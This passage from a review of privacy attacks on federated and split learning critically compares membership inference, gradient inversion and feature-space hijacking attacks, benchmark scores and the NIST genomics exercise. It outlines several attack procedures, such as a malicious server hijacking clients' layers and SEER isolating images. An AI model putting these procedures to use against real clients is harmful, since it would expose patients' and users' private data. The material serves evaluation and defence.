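| AGREvader | 80.4% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| FedPoisonMIA | 89.7% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 78.6% |

"Accuracy" here means accuracy in the attack's best round. The evaluator can identify that round because they have the answers, but an attacker generally cannot. Picking the best round also inflates accuracy by chance. Random guessing on 300 records would average 50%, but its best result in 800 independent rounds would be about 59%. Successive rounds are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the passive attack's 58% on CIFAR-10 could still be partly or wholly chance. Chance cannot explain results near 90%, so the gap between passive attacks and those that tamper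 with training is real.

FedPoisonMIA had another advantage in this test because the malicious client saw every honest update when it designed its own, which an ordinary client would not. A version without this knowledge reached 84.3% accuracy on Texas100 with 10 of 50 clients malicious. Even an attack with 90% accuracy does not reliably identify members when they are rare. If it has the same error rate on members and non-members, and 1 record in 100 is a member, about 8% of the records it labels as members are members.

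The passive attack did better on hospital records than on images, but this may reflect the model architecture rather than how much the data leak, because Mo and colleagues used a fully connected network for Texas100 and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The comparison also depends on how many clients take part. In the results above, eight of the ten clients took part in each round. When all ten did, FedPoisonMIA's accuracy on evenly split CIFAR-10 fell to 84.7%, below its 89.3% on Texas100.

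Uneven data usually weakened these attacks on images, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found. The difference may come from what each attacker can see. A malicious client judges membership from the shared model, which averages away much of what is peculiar to any one client. A server can inspect each client's model, where a client with unusual data may stand out.

### Record, person or client

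An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital treated someone rarely has the exact record the hospital used in training. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish between inferring the membership of a record, a person (whom they call a subject) and a client. When the clients are phones, each usually corresponds to one person, but a hospital holds many patients' records, and one patient may have records at several hospitals.

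One study tested whether an attacker could tell if a person's data had been used in training. It used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters by 3,500 writers, and spread the images of 1,750 writers across 16 clients, leaving the other writers out. The attacker had images by each writer that the clients had not trained on, and took a low loss on them as a sign that the writer was a member. To set the loss threshold, the attacker needed to know whether a few writers were members. Five writers were enough for a strong attack, but with only one the result was close to guessing.

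The attack did about as well when clients trained a model through federated learning as when one party trained it on their pooled data. Models that each client trained alone leaked less.

Suri and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy at ε = 4, applying it to each unit in turn. F1 combines precision and recall, and recall is another name for the true positive rate (TPR).

| What DP protects | Attack accuracy | Attack F1 | Model accuracy |
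|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 0.83 | 91.9% |
| Each record | 73% | 0.76 | 85.1% |
| Each person | 65% | 0.72 | 81.5% |
| Each client | 51% | 0.67 | 41.0% |

When half the candidates are members, an attacker who calls everyone a member gets an F1 of 0.67, with precision 0.5 and recall 1, so that score alone does not show that an attack works. The table also shows that ε = 4 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one image or all of a writer's images. Noise calibrated to hide single images left much of the evidence about a writer who had 70 images in the training data.

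The same attack failed on a model trained to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Suri and colleagues treated each of 660 characters as a person, and the attack was right 50% to 51% of the time. Inference about people works only if they differ in ways the model can learn. Shakespeare's characters presumably use letters in much the same way, so training on one character's lines improves the model's predictions for all of them.

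### The 2025 NIST genomics exercise

In all these studies, the researchers who proposed an attack or defence also designed the test. In 2025, NIST held a public exercise in which outside teams attacked models it had prepared. The stated purpose was to learn how well differential privacy protects genomic data when the central server is untrusted (NIST, 2025).

In the first task, a model predicted soybean seed coat colour, one of four categories, from 125,767 gene variants. The organisers divided the plants into five parts, gave one to each of four clients and held out the fifth. Each client trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs at three privacy levels: no differential privacy, ε = 200 and ε = 10.

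The teams acted as a server that could query each client's model. For each client, they received 23 to 95 "relevant" records, which might be members, and 20 to 83 "external" records, which were not members. They also received the membership list of Client 4, as if that client were colluding with the server. They had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 further records. NIST scored the answers by accuracy. A team could submit up to three entries before each leaderboard update, and the best one counted.

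The leading attack appears in de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. It had four steps.

1. Train seven standard classifiers to separate a client's relevant records from its external ones, using the outputs of that client's model. The labels are unreliable, since 10 of Client 4's 23 relevant records were not members.
2. Feed the seven verdicts and the record's loss to an eighth classifier, which learns from Client 4's true membership list how much to trust each one.
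3. Adjust this classifier to each other client with that client's external records.
4. Assign the record to the client with the highest score, provided that the score clears a threshold for that client and is more than 1.5 times the average across clients. Otherwise, call it a non-member.

During the exercise, de Carvalho Bertoli settled conflicts between clients by looking at plots of the scores, and later turned that judgement into the rule in step 4. The table shows the share of the 73 records that each attack assigned correctly.

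| | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading attack | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Best other entry in the paper's comparison | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Random assignment | about 26% | about 26% | about 26% |

Guessing would be right about 26% of the time because there are more than two possible answers. The paper's counts imply that none of the 73 records belonged to Client 4, which leaves three clients or "none". De Carvalho Bertoli describes 53.4% as in line with the 53% to 60% that LiRA's inventors reported for good attacks on standard datasets. That comparison is misleading because guessing gives 50% in an ordinary yes-or-no test.

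An early summary for the organisers, Mitchell's *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025), reported that most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of the records, even with differential privacy. Guessing would achieve about the same rate.

### How much the soybean scores support

Without DP, the lead is 39 correct records against 22, which is significant on a two-proportion test (z = 2.84, above the usual cut-off of 1.96). At ε = 200, the lead is 28 against 21, which is not significant. The paper reports z = 1.44 for this comparison, although the published percentages give about 1.2. The leading attack still beat guessing, which would get about 19 right.

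De Carvalho Bertoli describes a steady decline as privacy tightens. By the same test, the whole drop from 39 to 18 is significant, but neither step is significant on its own (z is about 1.8 for each). Noise was also not the only difference in the first step, because the clients without DP used batch normalisation and the Adamax optimiser, while those with DP used layer normalisation and plain gradient descent.

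Because the teams never saw the full answers for the 73 records, the paper measures TPR at low FPR on Client 4 alone:

| | Limit on FPR | Leading attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 1% | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| No DP | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 200 | 1% | 30.8% | 0% |
| ε = 200 | 3% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| ε = 10 | 1% or 3% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from 13 members and 103 non-members, so the 1% limit on false positives allows only one mistake. The 30.8% is 4 of the 13 members, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 61%. The zero at ε = 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%.

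The paper concludes that combining several signals finds leakage at ε = 200, where LiRA fails. But the LiRA in this test used no shadow models, because the teams had far too few similar records. It compared a record's loss with the losses of known non-members, so it lacked the correction for easy records that distinguishes LiRA from a simple threshold. Unlike LiRA, the leading attack also learned from Client 4's own labels, with some records held back for testing. The result shows that one signal was not enough here, but not how a full LiRA would have performed.

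Training for 100 epochs helped the attackers, because a network trained that long on so few plants with so many features memorises its data. Clients in a real system would usually train for far fewer epochs per round, so De Carvalho Bertoli ran a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds with 1, 5 or 20 local epochs and measured how well the model predicted seed colour for new plants. Accuracy was about 93% without DP, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10. Guessing gives about 25%, so the setting that stopped the attack also largely stopped the model from learning. The simulation did not rerun the attack, so it does not show how much an attacker would learn from these models.

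The organisers drew a different conclusion about noise. According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the most successful membership attacks did about equally well at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and without DP. The best attack on the most exposed client reached 80%, which is compatible with the 53.4% because the 80% covers a single client and the 53.4% covers all 73 records. The similar results with and without DP are harder to reconcile with a fall from 53.4% to chance. The organisers may have been referring to other entries, or may have looked at clients separately.

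While preparing the models, the organisers also found that attacks still worked after added noise had left the models unable to do their task. They had picked ε to keep accuracy at 70% or more for all but the smallest client, but they measured accuracy on the training data, where memorisation counts as success. A network can pass that test and still fail on new plants, and such a network is especially easy to attack.

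A MITRE team reasoned that soybeans from the same region would have similar genomes. It compressed the genetic data and compared many classifiers. Another team gave NIST's problem statement to OpenAI's GPT-4o and produced an attack that the organisers called highly successful.

The exercise also tested reconstruction attacks, first on soybean genomes and then on dog genomes. Most of a genome matches a publicly known default, so a high share of correct values is weak evidence that an attack worked. The organisers therefore scored about 30 highly variable genes that together identify more than 80% of individuals. On soybeans, the attacks recovered fewer than 10% of these genes. When the organisers gave credit for every correct zero in the encoded data, accuracy rose to nearly the share of zeros in that data.

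The testbed code and soybean data are publicly available on NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page, updated in October 2026, so researchers can repeat the test with more blind records and with DP and non-DP models of the same design.

### Property inference

Property inference has been tested much less, and Suri and colleagues observe that most research on privacy attacks concerns membership. They treat inference about a person as a special case of telling which of two data distributions a model was trained on. The distributions differ only in that person's data in this case, whereas for a property they might differ in the share of smokers among a hospital's patients.

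An attacker can build such an attack from auxiliary data by computing updates for batches with and without the property, training a classifier to separate them, and applying it to a real client's update. If the answer is yes or no, the evaluator can use the same scores as for membership, with the same caution about base rates. If the answer is a quantity, such as the share of smokers, the evaluator should compare the attack's error with the error from always guessing the typical share. Record-level differential privacy is not designed to hide such facts, because removing one patient hardly changes them.

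The NIST exercise included a test of this kind with dog genomes, called the "Hound Hunt". Teams had to say whether a gradient came from data that included a hound. They were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

That result may have more to do with weak attacks than with how little the gradients reveal. In the reconstruction task on the dog data, entries had also recovered few of the identifying genes. The organisers then gave the problem separately to MITRE and to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both reduced the number of dimensions and made the attack fit the way the data encode each gene, and accuracy rose to as much as 40%. The organisers report no similar second attempt at finding the hounds.

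## How are attacks compared when features or layers are split between parties?

In vertical federated learning (VFL) and split learning, the parties exchange separate messages for each record. The activations (layer outputs) that one party sends depend on its private features, and the gradients it gets back depend on the labels. A party that holds the labels may therefore try to reconstruct another party's features, and a party that holds only features may try to infer the labels.

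Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, built a benchmark for VFL that includes eight privacy attacks.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker uses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based scoring | Labels | Each record's gradient | Two classes, one of them rare |
| Direction-based scoring | Labels | Each record's gradient | Two classes, and the gradient of one known positive record |
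| Direct label inference | Labels | Each record's gradient | Nothing further |
| Batch-level label inference | Labels | The gradient for a whole batch | Nothing further |
| Passive model completion | Labels | Its own trained layers | A few labelled records per class |
| Active model completion | Labels | Its own trained layers, after altering how they learn | A few labelled records per class |
| Generative regression network | Features | The joint model's predictions | Freedom to query the model |
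| Training-based back mapping | Features | The other party's activations | Data like the private data, and freedom to query the model |

### Inferring labels

Suppose a bank knows which customers repaid their loans, and a retailer supplies shopping data. In the simplest form of VFL, each party outputs one number per class, and the bank adds the outputs and turns the sums into probabilities. The bank then sends the retailer a gradient with one entry per class, and only the entry for the true class is negative. iDLG uses the same sign to infer labels in ordinary federated learning. Here the retailer gets a separate gradient for each customer instead of an average, so it can infer every label.

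The signs are harder to read if the bank adds its own trainable layers, but with two classes the gradients still reveal the labels. If the bank has one such layer, the gradient for a customer is (p − y) × w, where p is the predicted probability of default, y is 1 for a defaulter and 0 otherwise, and w is a list of weights shared by everyone in the batch. Early in training on data with few defaulters, p might be about 0.02 for everybody. The gradient is then 0.02w for a customer who repaid and −0.98w for one who defaulted. Norm-based scoring separates the two groups by the length of their gradients, and direction-based scoring separates them by their opposite directions.

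The parties can encrypt the individual messages, but each still needs the unencrypted gradient for its own weights, summed over the batch. Batch-level label inference trains a network to find the labels that would produce that sum. In Zou and colleagues' tests without defences, this attack scored above 0.97 out of 1, as did direct label inference and direction-based scoring. Encryption also increased the time to train a logistic regression on 24,000 credit records from three seconds to about three hours, partly because the encrypted calculations could not use a graphics card.

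In model completion, the retailer adds a final layer to its part of the model and trains it on a few labelled customers (four per class in the benchmark). This works because the retailer's layers have already learned to separate the classes, and it needs no gradients from the current batch. In the active version, the retailer also takes larger training steps, which makes the joint model rely more on the retailer's layers.

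### Inverting activations

An attacker who knows the client's layers can reconstruct the input by searching for one that gives the same activations. This resembles gradient inversion but is easier, because each record has its own activations and the attacker does not have to differentiate a gradient. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on language models split between a client and a server. It assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows every parameter, including the client's, because it supplied the model. The simplest attack adjusts guessed embeddings until the activations match, then picks the nearest token to each. A stronger attack, BiSR, first trains a network to provide a good starting guess. Without a defence, both recovered more than 60% of the client's words on most tasks, ignoring word order, though the simpler attack did much worse on long instructions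 and mathematics problems than on short film reviews.

If the attacker does not know the client's layers, it can train a decoder, a network that turns activations back into inputs, on pairs of inputs and activations that it can get by running its own data through those layers. In VFLAIR's version, training-based back mapping, the attacker holds a tenth of the original training set and can query the model freely, which is a generous assumption in the attacker's favor.

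The feature-space hijacking attack in *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) needs neither the client's layers nor such queries. It targets split learning, where the server controls the gradients that train the client's layers.

1. The malicious server collects public data of the same sort as the client's, such as faces. It trains a small encoder that turns them into activations and a decoder that turns the activations back into images.
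2. When the client sends its activations, the server trains a third network, a discriminator, to tell them from the encoder's.
3. The server ignores the agreed task. It returns a gradient that makes the client's activations look more like the encoder's.
4. After enough rounds, the client's layers produce activations that the server's decoder can read, and the server decodes the client's images.

The third step only makes the two collections of activations look alike overall, so the client's layers could in principle give one face the activations of another. In the experiments, however, the decoded images closely resembled the originals. About 1,000 rounds were enough for handwritten digits and 3,000 for celebrity faces. The attack worked about as well when the server's public faces came from a dataset with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. When the server had never seen a given digit,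 the reconstructions of that digit were only slightly worse, except for zero. Replacing the decoder with a classifier let the server infer the gender of people in the photographs with over 90% accuracy.

The client's layers are trained for the decoder instead of the real task, so the client could in theory notice that the model is useless. However, clients often rely on the server to report how well training is going. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) describes later work by Erdogan and colleagues that gives clients two ways to detect the attack.

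### The position of the cut

When the model is split at a deeper layer, the client's layers can discard more of the input before the client sends anything to the server. Suppose a layer computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If the activation is 0.6, the server can work out that x was 0.8, but if it is 0, the server can infer only that x was 0.5 or less. Each additional layer can lose more information this way, and also makes the function the attacker must invert more complicated.

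Gu and colleagues gave the client between two and five layers of a language model. When the client held more layers, the balance between accuracy and privacy improved, particularly if the client added noise as a defence, but the client also had to do more computation. They ran every comparison with a defence tuned to its best setting, so the results show that defences work better when the client holds more layers, but not how much protection the extra layers give on their own.

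Giving the client more layers provided almost no protection against hijacking. Pasquini and colleagues split an image network at four depths, and the deeper splits slowed the attack but barely changed its final reconstruction error. The number of client layers matters much less in this attack because the server trains them to keep the information it wants. A benchmark that tests only an honest-but-curious server would therefore show a deep split giving protection that a malicious server can remove.

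Accuracy gives developers little reason to prefer one cut over another. Mao and colleagues tested cuts after each of the first four layers of a film recommender, and the right film appeared among the top ten suggestions 56.7% to 57.2% of the time. They chose to cut after the first layer to reduce the client's computation, and the activations at that cut have also passed through the fewest layers.

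### Table rows and faces

A table row is probably harder to reconstruct than a face. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and all faces share a layout, so an attacker can fill in what the activations leave out. An attacker who knows a customer's age can infer little about their postcode. Small errors also matter more in a table row, where a slightly wrong category code may mean a different occupation, than in a portrait, where a slightly wrong pixel is harmless.

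Mao and colleagues' results show that the attacker's powers matter, but not that rows of data are harder to recover than images. Their honest-but-curious attacker trained a generator to imitate the other party's data and did badly on film and book recommendation data, with an MSE of about 0.24 to 0.26. The same attack also failed on images, and they attribute the poor results to the difficulty of reconstruction for an attacker who only observes. When the server hijacked training instead, the error on the film data fell to about 0.0003, some 900 times lower.

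These errors are hard to interpret. The model's input is a list of numbers encoding a customer's attributes, and customers' lists are so similar that an attacker can get a low error by guessing a typical customer. A high error can be just as misleading. With the strongest setting of Mao and colleagues' own defence, the hijacking attack's error on the film data rose to 456, compared with 0.24 for the passive attack. An attacker would do better by guessing an average customer, so errors above that guess's error do not indicate extra privacy.

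The activations also revealed information that the reconstruction missed. An honest-but-curious server inferred an age attribute of the customers in the book data with about 79% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 55% when the client added enough noise to its activations, so most of the server's success came from the activations rather than from guessing the more common answer.

A later attack on VFL, *UIFV* (2024), did reconstruct tabular data. Its success rates on bank customer records were 81% to 99% in four settings that differed in what the attacker could do, even with a defence designed for VFL in place.

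### VFLAIR's score for defences

Zou and colleagues' library supports 13 datasets, but they ran the attacks on three: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and tagged web photographs (NUS-WIDE). Besides the eight privacy attacks, the benchmark includes three attacks in which a party corrupts the model's predictions. It tests eight defences, most of which add noise to the messages, delete small gradient entries or disguise the labels. One, called MID, trains the parties' layers to keep as little information as possible about the secret.

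To rank the defences, Zou and colleagues combine privacy and accuracy in a Defense Capability Score:

DCS = 1 / (1 + √[(1 − β) · AP² + β · (MP − MP\*)²])

AP is the attack's performance on a scale from 0 to 1, MP is the model's accuracy with the defence, and MP\* is its accuracy without one. The weight β is 0.5. A defence that stops the attack completely without reducing accuracy scores 1. Scores are averaged within each type of attack, then across types. MID came first on all three datasets, and the ranking of the defences changed little for most values of β.

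One of the score's weaknesses is its range. If the attack succeeds completely and accuracy is unchanged, the formula gives 1 / (1 + √0.5) = 0.586, so a defence that does nothing gets more than half the maximum score.

An attack that only guesses should count as a complete failure, but the formula puts complete failure at AP = 0. Guessing gives an AP of 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten, so a defence that reduces the attack to guessing can score at most 0.739 and 0.934 respectively. In the two-class case, that defence can score no higher than one that leaves a ten-class attack right half the time.

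A defence can even raise its score by pushing a two-class attack below chance. On NUS-WIDE, one defence scored 0.764 against the two-class attacks, so at least one attack had an AUC of 0.44 or less. Reversing that attack's answers would give an AUC of at least 0.56, so a little information still leaked despite the higher score.

The problem is worse for reconstruction, where AP is 1 minus the MSE and every feature lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows nothing can guess 0.5 for every feature and get an MSE of at most 0.25, so its AP is at least 0.75 and the defence cannot score above 0.654. Du and colleagues dismissed reconstructions below 10 dB as harmless, but a reconstruction at 10 dB has an AP of 0.9, which counts as near-total success under this score.

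Every defence scored between 0.58 and 0.62 against reconstruction. Zou and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is harder to prevent than the other attacks, but the scoring formula would give low scores even if reconstruction were easy to prevent. Their MNIST pictures are better evidence, because the outlines of the digits remained visible under each defence's best setting.

Averaging hides this weakness. The best setting of MID on MNIST scored 0.82 overall, the average of 0.85 for label inference, 0.62 for reconstruction and 0.91 for each of the two types of attack on predictions. The attacks on predictions have nothing to do with privacy but make up half of the average, so the 0.82 would mislead a company worried only about its customers' features.

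The formula also trades privacy against accuracy at a fixed rate. Suppose a model is 90% accurate without a defence. One defence keeps that accuracy, but the attack is still right 30% of the time. Another stops the attack entirely but reduces accuracy to 60%. Both score 0.825, although a bank would probably reject the second and a hospital might reject the first.

An earlier benchmark, *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), grades defences out of 5. In tests on logistic regression, none of the five defences got a 5. Two that add noise got a 4 against most attacks, but all five did poorly against model completion. The paper recommends cryptography when speed is not important. A coarse grade avoids false precision but still combines attack performance and accuracy. Reporting them separately, as Zou and colleagues also do in their graphs,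 lets readers apply their own priorities.

### The same score for language models

Gu and colleagues use the same formula to compare nine defences against three inversion attacks and two label attacks. Their framework supports 18 datasets, and they used seven for the comparison. In the U-shaped arrangement, the client keeps the labels and the last layers but must send the server a gradient from those layers, and the server can try to infer the labels from it.

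MID again ranked first. On film reviews it scored 0.851, against 0.788 for the strongest noise setting, which Gu and colleagues describe as differential privacy with ε = 50. That guarantee lets the probability of an output differ by a factor of up to e^50, about 5 × 10²¹, so any protection comes from the noise's effect on these particular attacks rather than from the formal guarantee.

They also conclude that models fine-tuned with LoRA resist privacy attacks better than fully fine-tuned ones. LoRA's average advantage in the combined score was 0.014, measured on one dataset and one small model, and full fine-tuning scored better with the noise defence. The score combines accuracy with leakage, so a difference this small does not show that the attacks recovered less.

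### Halved photographs

A benchmark for vertical federated learning (VFL) needs records whose features belong to different parties. Researchers usually simulate this by cutting each CIFAR-10 image in half and giving the halves to two simulated parties. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on backdoors, in which a party trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden signal appears. Backdoors do not reveal private data, but the review exposes a problem of method, since every earlier study evaluated its attack or defence on CIFAR-10, which Zhao and colleagues call unrealistic for VFL.

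One comparison reran nine attacks under identical conditions on CIFAR-10 and on five datasets that divide more naturally between parties. One attack succeeded 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 36% on a table with 18 classes. Another succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on NUS-WIDE, where there were only two classes and random guessing would succeed about half the time. The attacks ranked differently on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, rather than all looking stronger or weaker.

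Zhao and colleagues did not test privacy attacks, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. However, two of the three datasets on which VFLAIR tests privacy attacks consist of pictures cut in half. Both halves show the same object, so a party that holds one half can guess something about the other. A bank and a retailer may be able to infer much less about each other's data. Zhao and colleagues also class VFLAIR's datasets as unrealistic, which seems too harsh for NUS-WIDE. In that dataset, one party holds numerical descriptions of photographs and the other holds their tags, and Zhao and colleagues include the same collection among their own realistic datasets.

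### Comparison with ordinary federated learning

Neither VFLAIR nor VFLAIR-LLM runs ordinary federated learning alongside the systems it tests. Zou and colleagues compared versions of VFL with one another and found that attacks did worse when the party with the labels trained layers of its own instead of adding up the outputs, and when the parties took five local steps between messages instead of one. These results can guide a company that has already chosen VFL, but they do not show whether VFL leaks more than a system like Gboard's.

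Scores from separate papers are not directly comparable. Pasquini and colleagues calculate MSE on pixels between −1 and 1, which makes the MSE four times larger than on the 0-to-1 scale common in gradient inversion. Their MSE of 0.04 would be 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a PSNR of 20 dB. Their attack also assumes a malicious server that holds public images similar to the private ones, while many gradient inversion attacks assume a server that only observes.

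VFL and ordinary federated learning suit data divided in different ways, so a direct comparison would be artificial. Split learning can handle the same division of data as ordinary federated learning, so those two can be compared fairly. The evaluator would give the same clients the same images and network, train once by each method, and allow the server the same knowledge and computing time in both. The test would have to cover a whole training run, since split learning sends activations for every image in every pass, while a FedAvg client may send one update after several passes. It should also record whose data the server recovered. Secure aggregation can hide which client contributed what to a federated update, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that a split-learning server always knows which client sent the activations.

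## How can a benchmark overstate the risk to a deployed system?

Most tests of gradient inversion give the attacker better conditions than a real server would have. In these tests, the server typically receives the exact gradient of one small batch from one known client, often computed on an untrained network, and sometimes it also has the labels. An attack that succeeds under these conditions may still pose little danger to Gboard's users or to a group of hospitals.

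### Which assumptions could a real server meet?

Du and colleagues sort the assumptions in the attack literature into six levels, from the easiest for a server to meet to the hardest.

| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the size of each input and the number of examples | Readily available |
| 1 | General priors, such as the smoothness of images | Readily available |
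| 2 | The distribution of the clients' data | Strong, though a server can sometimes estimate it from public data |
| 3 | The client's learning rate, batch size, epochs and optimiser | Strong, and typically unavailable |
| 4 | The batch-normalisation statistics of the private batch | Strong, because clients need not upload them |
| 5 | Freedom to tamper with the model or the protocol | Unrealistic, because clients would notice |

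The ranking doesn't account for differences between servers. Suppose five hospitals train a model together and one of them runs the server. That hospital already has scans like those of the others, so it has what level 2 requires. It usually has what level 3 requires too, because whoever runs the training normally chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs and sends them out with the model. Even level 4 can be easy, since Valadi and colleagues showed that a client that takes one step and shares its running averages reveals the exact batch statistics.

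Level 5 combines two separate obstacles, access and concealment. A server operator already controls the model it sends out, so it only has to hide its changes. An intruder who can read the server's files but not alter them cannot tamper with the model, even if the clients never check it for changes.

Du and colleagues' ranking puts the gradient at level 0, among the things that any server has. This is its most questionable entry, even though they also test clients that take several steps, because a server running FedAvg or secure aggregation does not receive one client's exact gradient, which is one of the attacker's biggest advantages.

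### The University of Toronto tests

Wang, Hugh and Li (2024), in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, removed several of these advantages from DLG and Inverting Gradients, starting with the weights of the untrained network. The published code for both attacks draws these weights from a range of −0.5 to 0.5. PyTorch's default range is ±1/√n for a layer with n inputs, or ±0.1 for 100 inputs. Wider weights produce larger and more informative gradients. With PyTorch's default weights, DLG's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were very noisy, and with a trained network they were hardly recognisable. Even with the wider weights, DLG needed a lucky random starting image.

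They also had the client send its change in weights instead of a gradient. Dividing that change by the learning rate no longer gives the gradient if the client uses momentum, weight decay or a changing learning rate, all of which are common in practice. The server then has to simulate the client's training, which requires the details at level 3. Reconstructions were clearly worse after only two local steps on one image each. Inverting Gradients recovered one image from a single batch of 16.

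The last change corrected the code for Inverting Gradients and GradInversion, which had the same evaluation-mode mistake as the text attacks. On untrained ResNets, batch normalisation has almost no effect in evaluation mode, but in training mode it normalises using the private batch's statistics. After the correction, Inverting Gradients recovered almost nothing from untrained networks. On networks trained to over 60% accuracy, the mode made little difference, and a few objects remained recognisable, such as a four-legged animal in a batch of eight.

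These results are good evidence that the older attacks depended on favourable settings, but the tests were less realistic than the word "production" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and training time in a simulation of 100 clients training for five epochs, but they ran the attacks on far simpler cases, with one client and usually a handful of images. Since the attacks did badly there, they would presumably do worse against a client with hundreds of images, but Wang and colleagues inferred this without testing it. Contrary to the usual expectation, a client's update seemed to reveal more when the client trained on the same batch for more epochs, particularly with the deeper ResNet-152.

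Tests also tend to use uncompressed updates, while many deployed systems compress them to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues simulated 100 clients and found that rounding each gradient entry to 2 bits, which leaves only four possible values, defeated the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, hardly affected the attacks even when it damaged the model. Their claim that such measures work without significant harm to accuracy is generous, because they accept losses of up to 30%.

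### What aggregation hides

According to Daly and colleagues, each training round in Gboard's earlier system combined updates from 6,500 phones, and secure aggregation let the server see only their sum. If each phone contributed ten messages of eight tokens, the sum would mix 520,000 tokens. Recovery by Shrikanth and colleagues' text attack had fallen to about 40% at 4,096 tokens, and FedLeak failed on the sum of three clients, so a round of 6,500 phones is far too large for passive attacks like these.

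The attacker also sees nothing from phones that do not take part. While Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. An attacker targeting the owner of one of the available phones would have had less than a one in four chance that the phone contributed.

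This protection depends on an honest server, because the server chooses which phones to invite. Secure aggregation has a similar weakness, because a server that filled a round with fake clients and one real phone could subtract the fake updates from the sum to recover the real one. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) points out that secure aggregation also does nothing to protect the finished model, which can reveal who was in the training data. The passive attacks on single updates are therefore of little use for judging the risk to a system like Gboard, but membership inference against the released model remains relevant.

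Some malicious-server attacks are designed to work even when client gradients are aggregated. One approach is to send clients different models. If every client but one receives a model that produces zero gradients, the sum is the remaining client's gradient. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) think attacks that need different models are easy to prevent. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, they propose SEER, an attack that sends every client the same model.

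1. The server picks a property that probably only one image in a batch has, such as being the darkest.
2. It uses auxiliary images to imitate a client, and trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. One part of the decoder removes the other images' contributions from the gradient, and another part turns the remainder into a picture.
3. It sends the model to the clients and runs the decoder on the gradient that comes back.

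Garov and colleagues report that SEER recovers images from batches of up to 512. Much of its effectiveness comes from batch normalisation, which makes each image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. The server can therefore target the darkest image in the batch, whatever its actual brightness, and over 90% of the time exactly one image qualifies.

Under secure aggregation, each client normalises its own batch, so every batch has its own darkest image. SEER then has to add an absolute threshold, and the chance that exactly one image in the sum meets it falls to about 37%, the same limit as for Fishing. If a server could make five independent attempts, it would have about a 90% chance of isolating an image at least once. SEER also assumes that clients send the gradient of a single step, which phones using FedAvg do not.

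### What a deployment discloses

Outsiders usually cannot test a deployed system as they can a benchmark. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, describe Google's earlier system as sharing only updates intended for immediate aggregation. With substantial effort, an owner could inspect the phone's software to check that it applied secure aggregation, but nobody outside Google could check what the server did. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed verifying the server's privacy guarantees as a key challenge.

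The system Google announced in October 2026 discloses much more. Each phone attaches a policy to its encrypted data, naming the approved programs. Google publishes the policy and the programs in a public log, so outsiders can read the code that adds the noise. Google can still load settings while a program runs and keep some of the processing of each user's data secret, but auditors can read how the public program uses both.

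Daly and colleagues also publish the privacy guarantee, stated in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of DP that makes it easier to add up the privacy loss over many rounds. The value fell from 0.641 for the previous English model to 0.215 for the new one. By the standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion, ε fell from about 8.3 to about 4.7, and the limiting factor e^ε fell from about 4,100 to about 106. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

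Daly and colleagues' experiments measure how many phones contribute, how much noise the training needs and how well people type, but they do not include an attack. A benchmark of gradient inversion would not test the new system's privacy, because its gradients never leave the secure hardware. The operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain. An evaluator would have to test the noisy models that leave the hardware and the hardware itself, including its side channels (indirect clues such as timing).

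### Millions of phones or a few hospitals

The protections that matter most depend on who the clients are. Du and colleagues argue that real clients are hard to attack because each typically holds thousands or tens of thousands of examples and so takes many training steps before sending an update. This fits hospitals better than phones. A hospital with 10,000 scans and batches of 16 takes 625 steps in one epoch, while a phone with 40 messages and batches of 10 takes four. A single phone's update is therefore more exposed than a hospital's, and the phone relies for protection on being one of 6,500 clients.

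Hospitals have fewer partners, so summing the updates hides each hospital's update less well. With three hospitals, any two together could work out the third's update from the sum. Hospitals also take part in every round with the same patients, which helps membership inference and attacks such as VGIA, the attack on tables. But they know who runs the server, can sign contracts with the operator, and employ people who could examine the model they receive.

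A benchmark that attacks one client's gradient greatly overstates what the server can see when a keyboard app is trained with federated learning. It may be fairly accurate for three hospitals that take one training step per round, especially if they do not use secure aggregation.

### Would a client notice a tampered model?

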